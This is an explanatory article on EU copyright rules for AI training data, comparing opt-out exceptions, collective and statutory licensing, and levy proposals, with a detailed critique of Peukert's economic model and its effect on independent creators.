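# Statutory licensing of AI training data in the European Union and its effect on independent creators

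## EU copyright law on AI training and the kinds of licence

Statutory licensing of AI training data would let AI companies train models on copyrighted works without permission, in return for a payment set by law or by a public authority. Creators could not refuse the use. EU law contains no such licence today. A study for the European Parliament recommended one in December 2025, but Parliament backed voluntary licensing in March 2026. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, is preparing a change to copyright law. The outcome matters a good deal to independent creators, meaning people who make protected works without a publisher, label, agency or employer to bargain for them.

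### Why training involves copying

Under copyright law, copying a picture or text requires permission, but looking at it or reading it does not. The EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors the exclusive right to allow or forbid "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", so even a short-lived copy that no human sees counts as a reproduction.

Training a generative model produces such copies at several points. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads text and images. The developer stores the files, removes duplicates and junk, and converts the rest into numbers. The training software then loads this material in batches and adjusts the model's internal values until its predictions come closer to the examples. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepted that training a language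 model on protected works involves reproducing them. An Advocate General is an independent adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, and the judges have yet to rule. Whether the finished model also contains copies is a separate dispute.

An AI company that trains in the EU therefore needs either the rightsholder's permission or an exception, a rule that allows copying without permission.

### The two exceptions of 2019

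The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market created two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. EU lawmakers agreed on that definition before generative AI became a mass product, and lawyers still disagree about whether it covers AI training. Advocate General Szpunar thinks it does. According to the CJEU's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the exception permits training as a general rule.

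Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids the mining has no effect.

Commercial AI developers rely on Article 4, which allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, for any purpose, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Unlike Article 3, it lets rightsholders opt out of the exception by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner", for instance with a machine-readable signal for material on the open web. Neither article provides for any payment.

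The opt-out works poorly in practice. The most common signal is robots.txt, a text file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and some studies suggest that many crawlers ignore the file, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. A rule that keeps out AI crawlers may also keep out search engines. Developers complain that they cannot reliably detect every opt-out because there are many different signals and no standard format. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what makes an opt-out valid. In its submission *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name, also criticises the lack of a standard and the crawlers that disregard existing tools, and asks for an EU register of opt-outs.

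The opt-out's design creates two further weaknesses. A signal on a website protects only the copy there, not the same drawing on a client's page or in a stranger's post. An opt-out also cannot remove a work from a model already trained on it. A register based on digital fingerprints could help with the first weakness, because software would recognise the work itself wherever a crawler found it. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, its reply to Parliament's resolution of March 2026, describes a study, then close to completion, of such a register.

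### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI products and does not change the copyright exceptions. Two of its provisions concern copyright, and both bind companies that put general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots) on the EU market.

Article 53(1)(c) requires such a company to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. Recital 105, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that once a rightsholder has opted out, the company needs authorisation to mine the work. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. From 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, the Commission consulted on which other opt-out signals they should honour (CADE, *Commission opens consultation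 on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*), but the question remains unsettled.

Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of the content used for training, and the Commission issued a template in July 2025. A company must describe its datasets and list the large public ones. It must also name its crawlers, state when they collected data, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A newspaper can expect to find its site on the list, but a single artist's site will usually be too small to appear. An artist who shows work on a big portfolio platform will see the platform's name but learn nothing about their own pictures. The Commission recommends that companies answer rightsholders who ask about a particular domain, but does not require it.

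The Commission's AI Office supervises both duties and can enforce them from August 2026. The duties are meant to make the opt-out effective and infringement easier to spot. Neither entitles creators to payment, which still has to come from a licence.

### Six arrangements and two questions

Most of the proposals in this debate can be distinguished by whether creators can refuse the use of their work and who sets the price.

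| Arrangement | Can the creator refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare exception | No | The legislature, at zero |
| Exception with opt-out | Yes, by reserving rights beforehand | The legislature, at zero, unless the creator opts out |
| Bilateral licence | Yes, by not signing | The creator and the AI company |
| Voluntary collective licence | Yes, by not entrusting works to the society | The collecting society and the AI company |
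| Extended collective licence | Yes, by withdrawing works | The collecting society and the AI company, for non-members too |
| Statutory licence | No | The law or a public authority |

A freelance illustrator might show her drawings on her own public website, find most of her clients through it, and not belong to a collecting society.

A bare exception allows the use without permission or payment. Article 3 already provides one for research, so a university may mine an illustrator's online portfolio for that purpose even if her site forbids it. If lawmakers gave companies the same freedom, she could keep her drawings out of training only by taking them offline, which would also hide them from clients.

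The present rule for companies is an exception with opt-out. Any AI company may copy an illustrator's portfolio for free unless she posts a valid reservation, in which case the company has to ask her permission.

The company would then ask her for a bilateral licence, a contract between one rightsholder and one AI company. In principle she can set her own price, but her few hundred drawings are a tiny part of what an image model needs, and negotiating with her may well cost the company more than the drawings are worth to it. The Kluwer post calls individual contracts unworkable for single authors at the scale of AI training.

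A collecting society, which EU law calls a collective management organisation, avoids that cost by bargaining for many rightsholders at once. It licenses their works, collects the fees and pays them out after deducting its expenses. GEMA does this for music in Germany, and VG Wort for texts. A voluntary collective licence covers only the works that the society's members have entrusted to it. Our illustrator would have to join a society for visual artists and give it a mandate for AI uses, and the society would have to find an AI company willing to sign. Until then, her position under Article 4 stays the same.

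Under an extended collective licence, the society negotiates as before, but the law also applies the licence to creators who never joined. Article 12 of the 2019 Directive lets member states authorise such licences for uses on their own territory, provided that the society is sufficiently representative and that non-members are treated equally and can withdraw their works easily at any time. The illustrator would be covered and entitled to a share without having done anything. However, she might never hear of the licence, and so would neither withdraw her work nor collect her share.

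Under a statutory licence, an AI company may use an illustrator's drawings without her permission but owes a fee at the official rate. She would probably receive the fee through a collecting society, if she registers with one. She could not withdraw her work from a company whose products she finds objectionable, or insist on a higher fee.

Mandatory collective management does not fit neatly into the grid. Creators can exercise a right only through a society, so the illustrator could not refuse on her own. The society still could, as the Kluwer post points out, so it can bargain, which a statutory licence rules out.

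Two other terms mainly concern payment. A remuneration right is a claim to payment for a use that the creator cannot forbid. If the right is unwaivable, the creator cannot sign it away, which matters to freelancers whose clients' contracts demand all rights. A levy is a charge on AI companies, usually a share of revenue, that goes into a fund and is not tied to the use of any particular work. Lawmakers could attach either to a copyright exception. An exception with a remuneration right is close to a statutory licence. A levy may support the arts without giving individual creators any claim to payment.

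A company has little reason to buy a licence for material it may lawfully copy for free. As long as Article 4 stands, training licences therefore have value mostly where creators have opted out or the material is not openly accessible. An unreliable opt-out weakens the bargaining position of everyone who wants to sell licences, including collecting societies.

### Where the legislation stands

The Commission began the current reform on 13 May 2026 with a call for evidence that ran until 25 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*. Its stated aims were to improve the conditions for paying creators and to make it easier for providers of generative AI to access protected content. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a paper from the European digital policy think tank Open Future, argues that these aims conflict, because stricter opt-out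 rules make data harder to obtain and broader exceptions leave rightsholders unpaid. Of the six arrangements in the grid, only the statutory licence is designed to meet both aims. It makes access easier by removing the creator's right to refuse, and it requires payment for the use.

The European Commission has not said that it wants a statutory licence. In its reply to Parliament's resolution of 10 March, it undertook to explore new measures that would make licences easier to conclude, with payment that respects the "market value" of the works. It mentioned individual and collective licensing but not a statutory licence. This wording suits negotiated prices better than an official rate, though it excludes neither. The Commission also promised to examine the effect of the text and data mining exceptions and to look at ways to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

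A targeted consultation followed, open from 29 September to 3 November 2026. The European Commission's notice, *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, lists four subjects: the use of protected content in AI, online piracy of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and copyright in scientific research. The Commission invited answers from rightsholders, AI providers, collecting societies, national authorities and consumer groups, among others. Its questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a separate section on licensing and enforcement in generative AI.

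National governments have since pressed for a quick proposal. Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, reports that on 20 November Germany and 14 other member states, including France, Poland and Spain, called for fair payment when AI companies use creative works. These governments also want AI companies to keep lawful access to protected content, so they face the same difficulty as the Commission in pursuing both aims. A week later the German press agency dpa reported on Germany's response to the consultation. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, providers would pay when their systems generate content, and collecting societies would pass the money to rightsholders who release their works for training. Rightsholders who object would continue to negotiate for themselves. The German government had not published its response by 28 November.

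Members of the European Parliament adopted a recommendation on an AI strategy for the cultural sector on 1 December, by 21 votes with three abstentions, which suggests a committee vote rather than a plenary one. Schlinger (2026), in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*, reports that the recommendation puts human creativity first. Two days later, thirteen countries made another appeal on Germany's initiative, which Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) describes as a call to revise the copyright rules so that AI companies have to pay creators.

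No draft law exists yet. In May, MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reported that a proposal might come in early 2027. According to Cornelißen, the Commission's work programme now schedules a package that touches on copyright for the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the text.

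## The economic case for a statutory licence

*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study written for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, makes the fullest economic argument for a statutory licence. Peukert, a professor at the University of Lausanne, proposes paying creators for the new works that AI systems need, at the lowest royalty that keeps those works coming. He thinks private negotiation cannot work with millions of rightsholders. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*, the study largely leaves aside whether EU law would allow such a licence.

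### Paying for new works rather than old ones

The argument starts from a distinction between the stock of existing works and the flow of new works made in each period. Copyright gives creators a reason to make new works by letting them charge for them. Paying an illustrator now for a drawing she finished in 2015 cannot increase the number of drawings made that year. For Peukert, a payment benefits society only if it leads to works that creators would not otherwise make.

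He cites historical evidence for both parts of this distinction. When Napoleon brought French copyright law to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. When Britain lengthened copyright terms in 1814 and the United States did so in 1998, prices rose but creators produced little or no extra work.

AI systems need a steady supply of new data because data age. In a field experiment on online news, personalised recommendations stopped having any effect on clicks after a day and a half without fresh data about the reader. Training data for language models age more slowly, and the study estimates that they lose half their usefulness in three to five years. Adding more old data helps less and less, and models trained on the output of other models can deteriorate. The supply of new work may also be shrinking, since studies of stock-photo platforms suggest that contributors upload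 about a fifth less once AI is introduced. In Yang and Zhang's (2024) two-period model, unpaid training works well while data are abundant but does harm once new data are scarce.

How much society would lose if AI got worse depends on how much people value it. Economists measure this as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Researchers asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up AI tools for a month, and the average answer was $98. Collis, one of the economists behind the estimate, multiplies this by 82.3 million users and twelve months to get $97bn for 2024. AI companies' US revenue that year was only about $7bn. Both figures appeared in a Wall Street Journal article by Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

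If users receive most of the value, they would also lose the most from stale data and pay most of the royalty through higher prices. Peukert therefore judges each copyright rule mainly by its effect on users.

Under this reasoning, an illustrator has no economic claim to payment for work she has already finished. Peukert even considers limiting the licence to future works, which would leave disputes over past training to existing law.

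### Why negotiation falls short

When a creator and an AI company negotiate, nobody represents the users. The creator asks for as much as she can get. The company offers no more than the data will add to its own revenue, although most of the benefit goes to users. A deal can therefore fail even when users would gain far more from it than it costs.

The company also has to find the creator. About 13% of EU books still in copyright are orphan works, meaning nobody can identify or locate the owner. For newspapers from the early twentieth century, the share reaches 95%. Clearing the rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising the works. Music is also getting harder to clear, because the number of songwriters and publishers per track has tripled in sixty years.

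Peukert objects to letting creators refuse permission, as well as to the cost of asking for it. Creators who withdraw their works are not a random sample, so a model trained on the remaining works learns from a skewed sample of human output, and the harm does not fall on the creators who opted out. He therefore counts creators' loss of bargaining power as an advantage of the statutory licence, though this is the part of his case they are least likely to accept.

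Peukert (2025) argues in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* that only large publishers and platforms have the leverage and staff to negotiate with AI companies, and that only the richest AI companies can afford a series of such deals. Independent journalists and artists are often left out, even where their work is just as useful for training. The statutory licence he proposes would be open to any qualified developer and would pay large and small creators alike. A body similar to the US Copyright Royalty Board would review the fee. Peukert discloses that he is a member of VG WORT and GEMA, and that Google is among the companies that have supported his research with money or data.

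The failure of bargaining alone does not show that a statutory licence is the best replacement. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that rightsholders and AI companies cannot negotiate over so much content, but in his model a mechanism applied after the fact can produce higher expected welfare than conventional rights. His example is fair use, the American doctrine under which courts excuse some unlicensed copying.

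### How the model works

To compare the rules, Peukert builds a model that links the works available for training to the value of AI, and the value of AI to prices, royalties and new works. The first equation describes value:

A = σ^γ · D_s · μ^m

A is the price at which nobody would buy AI services, so a higher A means people value them more. D_s is the stock of works, and σ is the share of it that AI companies may use. The exponent γ determines how much missing works lower A. At the study's value of 2.88, losing 1% of the works lowers A by almost 3%.

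The last term, μ, is the maintenance ratio, which compares the new works that creators make with the number needed to keep the data fresh:

μ = D_f / (λ · D_s), but never more than 1

D_f is the flow of new works and λ is the rate at which the stock becomes outdated, set at 1.5% a month. With a stock of 1,000 works, creators would have to add 15 a month to replace the outdated ones. If they added only 12, μ would be 12/15, or 0.8. The exponent m determines how much a shortfall reduces A. With m set at 0.5, A would fall by about 11%. Adding more than 15 works a month would not raise A further.

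Demand follows a straight line, p = A − B·Q, where p is the price, Q the quantity sold and B the slope. AI companies pay a share r of their sales as a royalty. How far this raises the price depends on competition, which the model expresses as a number κ between 0 and 1, with higher values for fiercer competition:

p = A · (1 − κ) / (1 − κ·r)

Sales S equal p times Q. Creators receive a pool of (1 − τ)·r·S, where τ is the share spent on administration, set at 10%.

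Creators would still make most new works without a royalty, so the pool only has to pay for the rest. Peukert assumes that AI reduces the flow of new works by 21.4%, based on the fall in uploads on one photo platform. The threshold royalty is the lowest r at which the pool pays for these missing works and brings μ back to 1.

Total welfare adds up the gains of all three groups and subtracts the real costs:

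W = consumer surplus + AI companies' profit + royalties − cost of the additional works − administration

The royalty payment itself does not change total welfare, because one group pays what another receives. The royalty affects total welfare only through higher prices, administrative costs and the new works it funds.

Each copyright rule changes some of these terms. An exception makes the whole stock available (σ = 1) but raises no money, so μ stays below 1. If creators can opt out, σ falls too. In a licensing market, σ depends on how many creators agree to take part, and the two sides negotiate r. A statutory licence makes the whole stock available and sets the royalty at the threshold.

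### What the simulation finds

The statutory licence comes out well ahead. The table gives the results in billions of dollars a year.

| Rule | Total welfare | Consumers | AI companies | Creators, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the threshold royalty | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 |
| Exception without payment | 79.8 | 77.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
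| Exception with opt-out | 73.9 | 72.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Licensing market at the best rate for creators | 63.6 | 25.0 | 0.6 | 43.0 |

The totals are net of administrative costs. The split for the two exceptions and the AI companies' share in the last row follow from the model's formulas. Peukert stresses that the numbers illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, although he cites the $14bn advantage over the licensing market in his conclusions.

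The two exceptions do badly because nobody pays for the missing works. With μ at 0.786, A falls by 11%. Consumer surplus and sales depend on the square of A, so total welfare drops by about a fifth. The opt-out makes matters worse by removing works from the stock without raising money for new ones.

Creators' net income, meaning royalties minus the cost of the additional works, is $32.2bn in the licensing market but $3m under the statutory licence that the study recommends. Under this licence, they receive about $2.2bn in royalties and spend about the same amount making works that would not otherwise exist. Peukert describes this as making creators whole. The royalties cover their extra production costs but do not compensate them for commissions lost to AI.

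In the licensing market, creators receive far more than the new works cost to make. The extra money does not improve AI, because μ cannot rise above 1, so users pay more without getting a better service. In the model, an AI service would cost about $5 a month without a royalty, about $10 under the statutory licence and more than $100 in the licensing market. About a quarter of paying users would leave at the licensing-market price.

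This result does not depend on the bargaining problems described above. In the study's equation for opting in, a royalty of 3% of revenue persuades more than 99% of rightsholders to take part. At the far higher negotiated royalty, practically everyone joins and AI companies have the whole stock. The licensing market does worse in the simulation because creators charge too much, whereas the bargaining argument is that millions of creators never reach a deal. The $14.2bn gap therefore does not measure the damage from missing deals, as it would in a model where a few publishers sign contracts and most independent creators get nothing.

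The published totals also appear to subtract administrative costs twice, once before the royalties reach creators and again from total welfare. Correcting this would raise the licensing market's total to about $88.4bn and narrow the gap to about $10.6bn, but it would not change the ranking.

### A "modest" royalty of half of revenue

Peukert recommends a "modest" royalty, which works out at about 49% of AI companies' sales. In the results, creators receive $2.2bn of those sales in royalties and the companies keep the other $2.3bn as profit.

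The threshold royalty can be checked against the administrative costs, which are $243m, or 10% of gross royalties. AI companies must therefore pay about $2.43bn before deductions, which is 51% of revenue. The study's $2.3bn figure must be profit, although the study calls it revenue in one place, because the companies would otherwise owe more than they earned. The same calculation for the licensing market gives about 96%, which explains the price of more than $100 a month.

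The royalty of $2.43bn, half of the AI industry's revenue, is modest only relative to consumer surplus, of which it is about 2.5%. Before any royalty, the simulated industry has sales of about $2.25bn, less than it would owe under the licence. It can pay because prices double and only about 1% of paying users leave, so AI companies keep almost as much as before. However, the model leaves out computing and staff costs, so their "profit" is simply sales minus royalties. A real company that spends most of its revenue on computing could not pay half of that revenue in royalties so easily.

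The rate is this high partly because the revenue figure is low. To estimate US sales, Peukert takes OpenAI's worldwide revenue of $12bn, assumes that 15% of it comes from the United States because 15% of users live there, and divides the result by ChatGPT's 80% market share. That gives $2.25bn, less than a third of the $7bn that Collis reports for 2024.

AI companies have also grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Peukert's method would convert this to US industry sales of about $9.4bn. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $14.2bn for the worldwide consumer revenue of four large AI companies in 2025. If the pool stays at $2.43bn, the rate falls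 quickly as revenue rises.

| Revenue base | Revenue | Rate that raises $2.43bn |
|---|---|---|
| US industry in 2024, according to Collis | $7bn | 35% |
| US industry in late 2026, by Peukert's method | $9.4bn | 26% |
| Worldwide consumer revenue of four companies in 2025 | $14.2bn | 17% |
| OpenAI worldwide, annualised, November 2026 | $50bn | 5% |

The pool comes from a model of American users, and only the first two rows divide it by American revenue. The other two divide it by worldwide revenue, which makes the rate look too low because creators elsewhere would need to be paid too. The rate in the second row may be too high, since Americans probably account for a larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of its users. A royalty would also raise prices and so reduce sales. None of the four rates includes this effect, which would lower the required rate somewhat.

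Holding the pool constant makes sense if the cost of the missing works does not depend on how much AI companies sell. In that case, a percentage of sales that is right one year will be far too high a few years later. Peukert recommends periodic reviews, which would have to be frequent in an industry growing this fast.

### How solid are the inputs?

The simulation contains no European data on the value of AI. Peukert notes that people in six EU countries value a range of digital services at 64% of the American level on average, from 26% in Romania to 82% in Belgium. A European calculation would therefore start from a lower surplus per user, and it would also need to allow for differences in creators' earnings and production costs.

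Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the American consumer surplus from AI was $116bn in July 2025 and $172bn in March 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest figure, $183bn for July 2026. A larger surplus strengthens the case for protecting the quality of AI. But users value AI very differently. In July 2025 they wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month, while half would have accepted $3.39 or less. Because so many users place little value on AI, a price rise from $5 to $10 a month could drive away more people than a linear demand curve predicts. The surveys also measured how much people would accept to give up AI, which is usually more than they would pay to keep it.

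It is also unclear how much of this value depends on creative work. In the model, a fall in new works reduces the value of all AI use in the same proportion, including help with spreadsheets and code. In the March 2026 survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used AI for technical help or to look up information valued it more. Using it for writing or multimedia made no statistically significant difference to how much people valued it. New illustrations may therefore matter less to the total than the model assumes. Peukert considers m, the exponent for freshness, hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

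The study's estimate of the cost of new works rests on even weaker evidence. It takes a single estimate for recorded music, $1.14 per song in 2011, and adjusts it for inflation to $1.64. It then applies this figure to works of every kind, although no novelist or illustrator could produce a finished work for that amount.

The number of works, 404, is also a scaling choice rather than a real count. It equals the estimated monthly price in dollars at which demand for AI disappears. Multiplying $1.64 by the 404 works, the 1.5% that need replacing and the 21.4% shortfall gives about 2.1, close to the $2.2bn of additional production costs in the results. The threshold royalty therefore depends on a music estimate and a scaling choice, not on how many books, pictures or songs creators make.

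Higher costs could reverse the ranking. If the missing works cost about eight times as much, or roughly $13 each, the statutory licence would lose almost all its advantage over an unpaid exception. The royalty would have to exceed 90% of revenue, and the resulting prices would cancel most of the gain from fresher data.

The best royalty rate also depends on how competitive the AI market is. Peukert sets κ at 0.988, close to perfect competition, so that the model reproduces a large consumer surplus alongside small revenues. But revenues might instead be small because most people use free versions. Only a quarter of the users in the March 2026 survey had access to a paid subscription. In his article on licensing deals, Peukert also warns that a few companies could come to dominate AI. He acknowledges in the study that royalties do more harm in a concentrated market, where the best rate could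 fall to nearly zero. The risk of concentration, which makes a statutory licence attractive in the article, therefore weakens the economic case for a substantial royalty.

### Independent creators in the model

The model leaves out publishers and labels and treats all creators alike, from stars to part-time illustrators, so it cannot predict what any particular creator would earn. Peukert acknowledges that this matters, citing evidence that intermediaries take much of the revenue from copyright and that collecting societies pay relatively little to artists outside the top few.

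The pool is also only large enough to cover the cost of the missing fifth of new works, and no collecting society could tell which works those are. If it divided the money equally among all new works, each creator would get about a fifth of the production cost, or 35 cents for a work that cost $1.64 to make. This might be enough for someone who was close to carrying on anyway, but it would not bring back an illustrator who needs most of her costs covered. Paying for existing works from the same pool would leave even less for new ones.

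An independent creator could nevertheless do better under a statutory licence than in a market where she is left out of licensing deals. Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way to balance copyright* (2025) reports that music rightsholders usually oppose such licences because they expect lower payments than from negotiated deals. It adds that if the big AI deals mainly favour the major labels, many independent musicians might still be better off under a statutory licence, even if AI companies paid less overall. The $32.2bn in the simulated market does not show what these musicians would give up, because the simulation assumes that practically every creator has a licence and a share of the money.

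The model also leaves out the market in which creators sell their own work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models an image platform that sells two creators' pictures alongside an AI generator trained on them. If the platform does not pay for training, a creator who sells nothing leaves and takes her data with her. The platform therefore keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough for the weaker creator to find buyers.

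Once the platform has to share its AI revenue, this creator will stay on the platform for the training money alone. The platform can then raise the price of human-made pictures, and she loses all her sales to AI. Both creators are still better off and total surplus rises, but consumers lose, whereas in Peukert's model they gain. Luo and colleagues assume a single platform that shares revenue with creators who agree to training, so their result does not apply directly to a statutory licence for the whole web. It does suggest that payment can turn an independent illustrator from a seller of pictures into a supplier of data, who would depend on the formula for sharing the money. If the platform paid according to each creator's contribution to AI quality, someone whose pictures added little might earn too little to stay.

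### Why a rate that is too low costs more

A regulator would have to set the royalty without knowing most of these inputs, so it is certain to make errors. Peukert finds that a rate below the threshold does more harm than one slightly above it. If the rate is slightly above, creators still produce enough new works and AI keeps its value, though users pay somewhat more and a little more money goes to administration. If the rate is below, the pool cannot pay for all the missing works, so the data become stale and AI loses value for every user. Sales then fall, which shrinks the pool further.

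Under the model's formulas, with the threshold at 51% of revenue, a royalty of 56% would reduce total welfare by less than $0.1bn a year, while a royalty of 46% would reduce it by about $4bn. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err slightly on the high side, although his formal recommendation is the lowest rate that restores the supply of new works.

This advice assumes that more money reliably produces more works. If creators respond weakly to higher payments, or if most of the pool goes to people who would have made the same works anyway, raising the royalty does little to protect the supply of new works, and a rate below the threshold does less harm than the model predicts. The margin for error also shrinks when AI companies face little competition or when administration takes more of the money.

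## Proposals for a right to payment or a levy

Peukert would pay creators only enough to keep new works coming. Most other proposals that require payment but not permission are based on fairness. Their supporters argue that AI companies earn money from models they could not have built without human work, so the people who made that work should share in the income, even if they finished it decades ago. Supporters disagree about whether a company should pay before or after it has a product to sell, and whether the money should go to individual creators or into a fund for culture.

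### Paying for training

*Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright* (Geiger and Iaia, 2023) contains one of the earliest proposals, a statutory licence for training generative AI. Geiger and Iaia, legal scholars at Luiss University in Rome, call this kind of rule "permitted-but-paid", a phrase from the legal scholar Jane Ginsburg. They think it is justified where creative sectors that build on existing works would otherwise stagnate.

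In *The Forgotten Creator*, Geiger and Iaia (2024) base their proposal for a right to payment on fundamental rights. They weigh creators' right to benefit from their work against the right to science and culture and the freedom of artistic expression, which favour access to works for training. According to the copyright policy site infojustice, Geiger argued at a symposium in June 2025 that a right to payment should replace the EU's opt-out, which he thinks often fails to benefit creators.

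This argument supports payments to authors, but copyright often belongs to someone else. The European Parliament's resolution of March 2026 calls AI companies' widespread breaches of copyright a violation of creators' fundamental rights. The law professor Elena Izyumenko replied in October that payments defended in this way may leave creators "with little or nothing" (Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). The UN covenant that recognises the right protects people's interests in works of which they are the authors, and a record label that has bought a song's copyright is not its author. A payment scheme justified by human rights needs a rule that gets the money to the songwriter. Geiger would pay authors directly and cites existing 50/50 splits with producers as a precedent.

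Lucchi's *Generative AI and Copyright*, a July 2025 study for Parliament, makes a similar proposal for the sake of legal coherence. Lucchi, a law professor in Barcelona, argues that Article 4 lets companies extract information from works, such as facts and trends, but that generative models also absorb a work's expression, which copyright protects. Lucchi also objects to the opt-out because it treats silence as consent, as if anyone could copy a book unless the author had printed "no copying" on every page.

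Lucchi proposes a remedy in two stages. At first, developers would need creators' consent before training on their work. Later, a new copyright exception would let developers train without it, and creators would gain an unwaivable right to "equitable remuneration", the usual term in EU law for fair payment.

Lucchi's arguments for the two stages are hard to reconcile. Lucchi defends prior consent by citing collective licences, registries and the deals OpenAI has already signed as evidence that licensing can work at the scale of AI training. But the case for the later exception is that individual licensing is unworkable at that scale, and Lucchi doubts that even voluntary collective schemes would give creators enough bargaining power. Lawmakers have less reason to abolish consent in the second stage if licensing works well enough in the first, but if it works badly, the first stage could stop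 a good deal of training in the EU until the second begins.

Lucchi's reading of Article 4 has also become harder to defend since 2025, because Szpunar has concluded that the exception covers training. If the judges agree, requiring consent would take new legislation, not just a clarification of existing law. They may not decide the point, however. Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible because nothing suggests that Google trained its Gemini models on the claimant's articles. Lucchi's second stage does not depend on the outcome, because lawmakers could require payment for training whether or not Article 4 already permits it.

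Lucchi compares the new exception with voluntary blanket licences, extended collective licences and a flat levy. Voluntary licences leave out unwilling companies and fields without a collecting society, extended licences need an opt-out portal and cross-border coordination, and a flat levy is not tied to actual use. Lucchi recommends going straight to the exception and cites existing EU rules in support, including the one on cable retransmission of broadcasts. That rule is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it only requires rightsholders to act through a collecting society, which may still refuse permission.

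The study's model clause for the new law covers works to which the developer has lawful access. It applies to initial training, retraining and fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), but not to customers' use of the finished model. Elsewhere, Lucchi says companies supplying datasets should count as AI providers and file the same declarations. Member states would designate collecting societies to claim the money. The amount would depend on the scale of use, the kind of works and the commercial value of the resulting model. In fields without a collecting society, a sector fund or national registry could pay creators instead, and very small developers could pay a simplified lump sum.

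Lucchi's clause leaves unclear whether creators could still refuse to let companies train on their works. Its first paragraph permits training on condition of payment. Under paragraph 7, works with a machine-readable opt-out "shall not fall under the obligation in paragraph 1", unless someone has removed or ignored the signal without justification. Lucchi probably means that opted-out works stay outside the exception, so that a company would need permission to use them, since the literal reading would let companies use them for free, which cannot be the intention. But even if permission is required, a company that ignored the signal would seem to owe only the ordinary fee, so an opt-out would give creators little protection.

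### Charging developers before or after they earn

A developer has to pay a charge at the training stage after spending heavily but before selling anything. In *Win-Win*, Senftleben (2025), a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, makes this objection to current EU law, which requires companies to identify opt-outs, document their sources and buy any missing licences before they train. Senftleben thinks these burdens are likely to impede or even thwart innovation.

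Like Peukert, he expects developers to sign deals mainly with large rightsholders. He adds that models trained mostly on mainstream works produce mostly mainstream output.

Senftleben proposes letting developers train on everything for free, without having to honour opt-outs or list their sources. Once a company put a generative AI system on the market, it would owe a share of its revenue if the system could produce work that could replace human writing, art or music. The test would be whether the system's output would be original enough for copyright if a human had made it, and nobody would have to compare individual works. Most general chatbots and image generators would presumably meet this test, but a system that only forecasts electricity demand would not.

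Lucchi classes this charge as a levy on training, but Senftleben's draft rule would apply even without training on protected works. A company that trained an image generator only on nineteenth-century paintings would have to pay, because the generator's pictures could still displace a living illustrator's. Senftleben also wants the charge to make AI content more expensive so that human creators can compete with it. In Peukert's model, this price increase counts as a loss to users.

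A charge on revenue can solve the problem of early payment and keep the link to training. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) argues that the economic value of training often becomes clear only after a system is on the market, so payment should depend on deployment instead of on each act of copying. Suppose a start-up trains a model in 2027 and sells its first subscription in 2029. It would owe a training fee in 2027 even if the model later failed, but a revenue charge would apply only once it had sales in 2029. Under Lucchi's scheme, the right to payment arises from training, but the amount depends partly on the model's commercial value, which nobody knows in 2027, so the start-up would have to pay on an estimate or settle up later.

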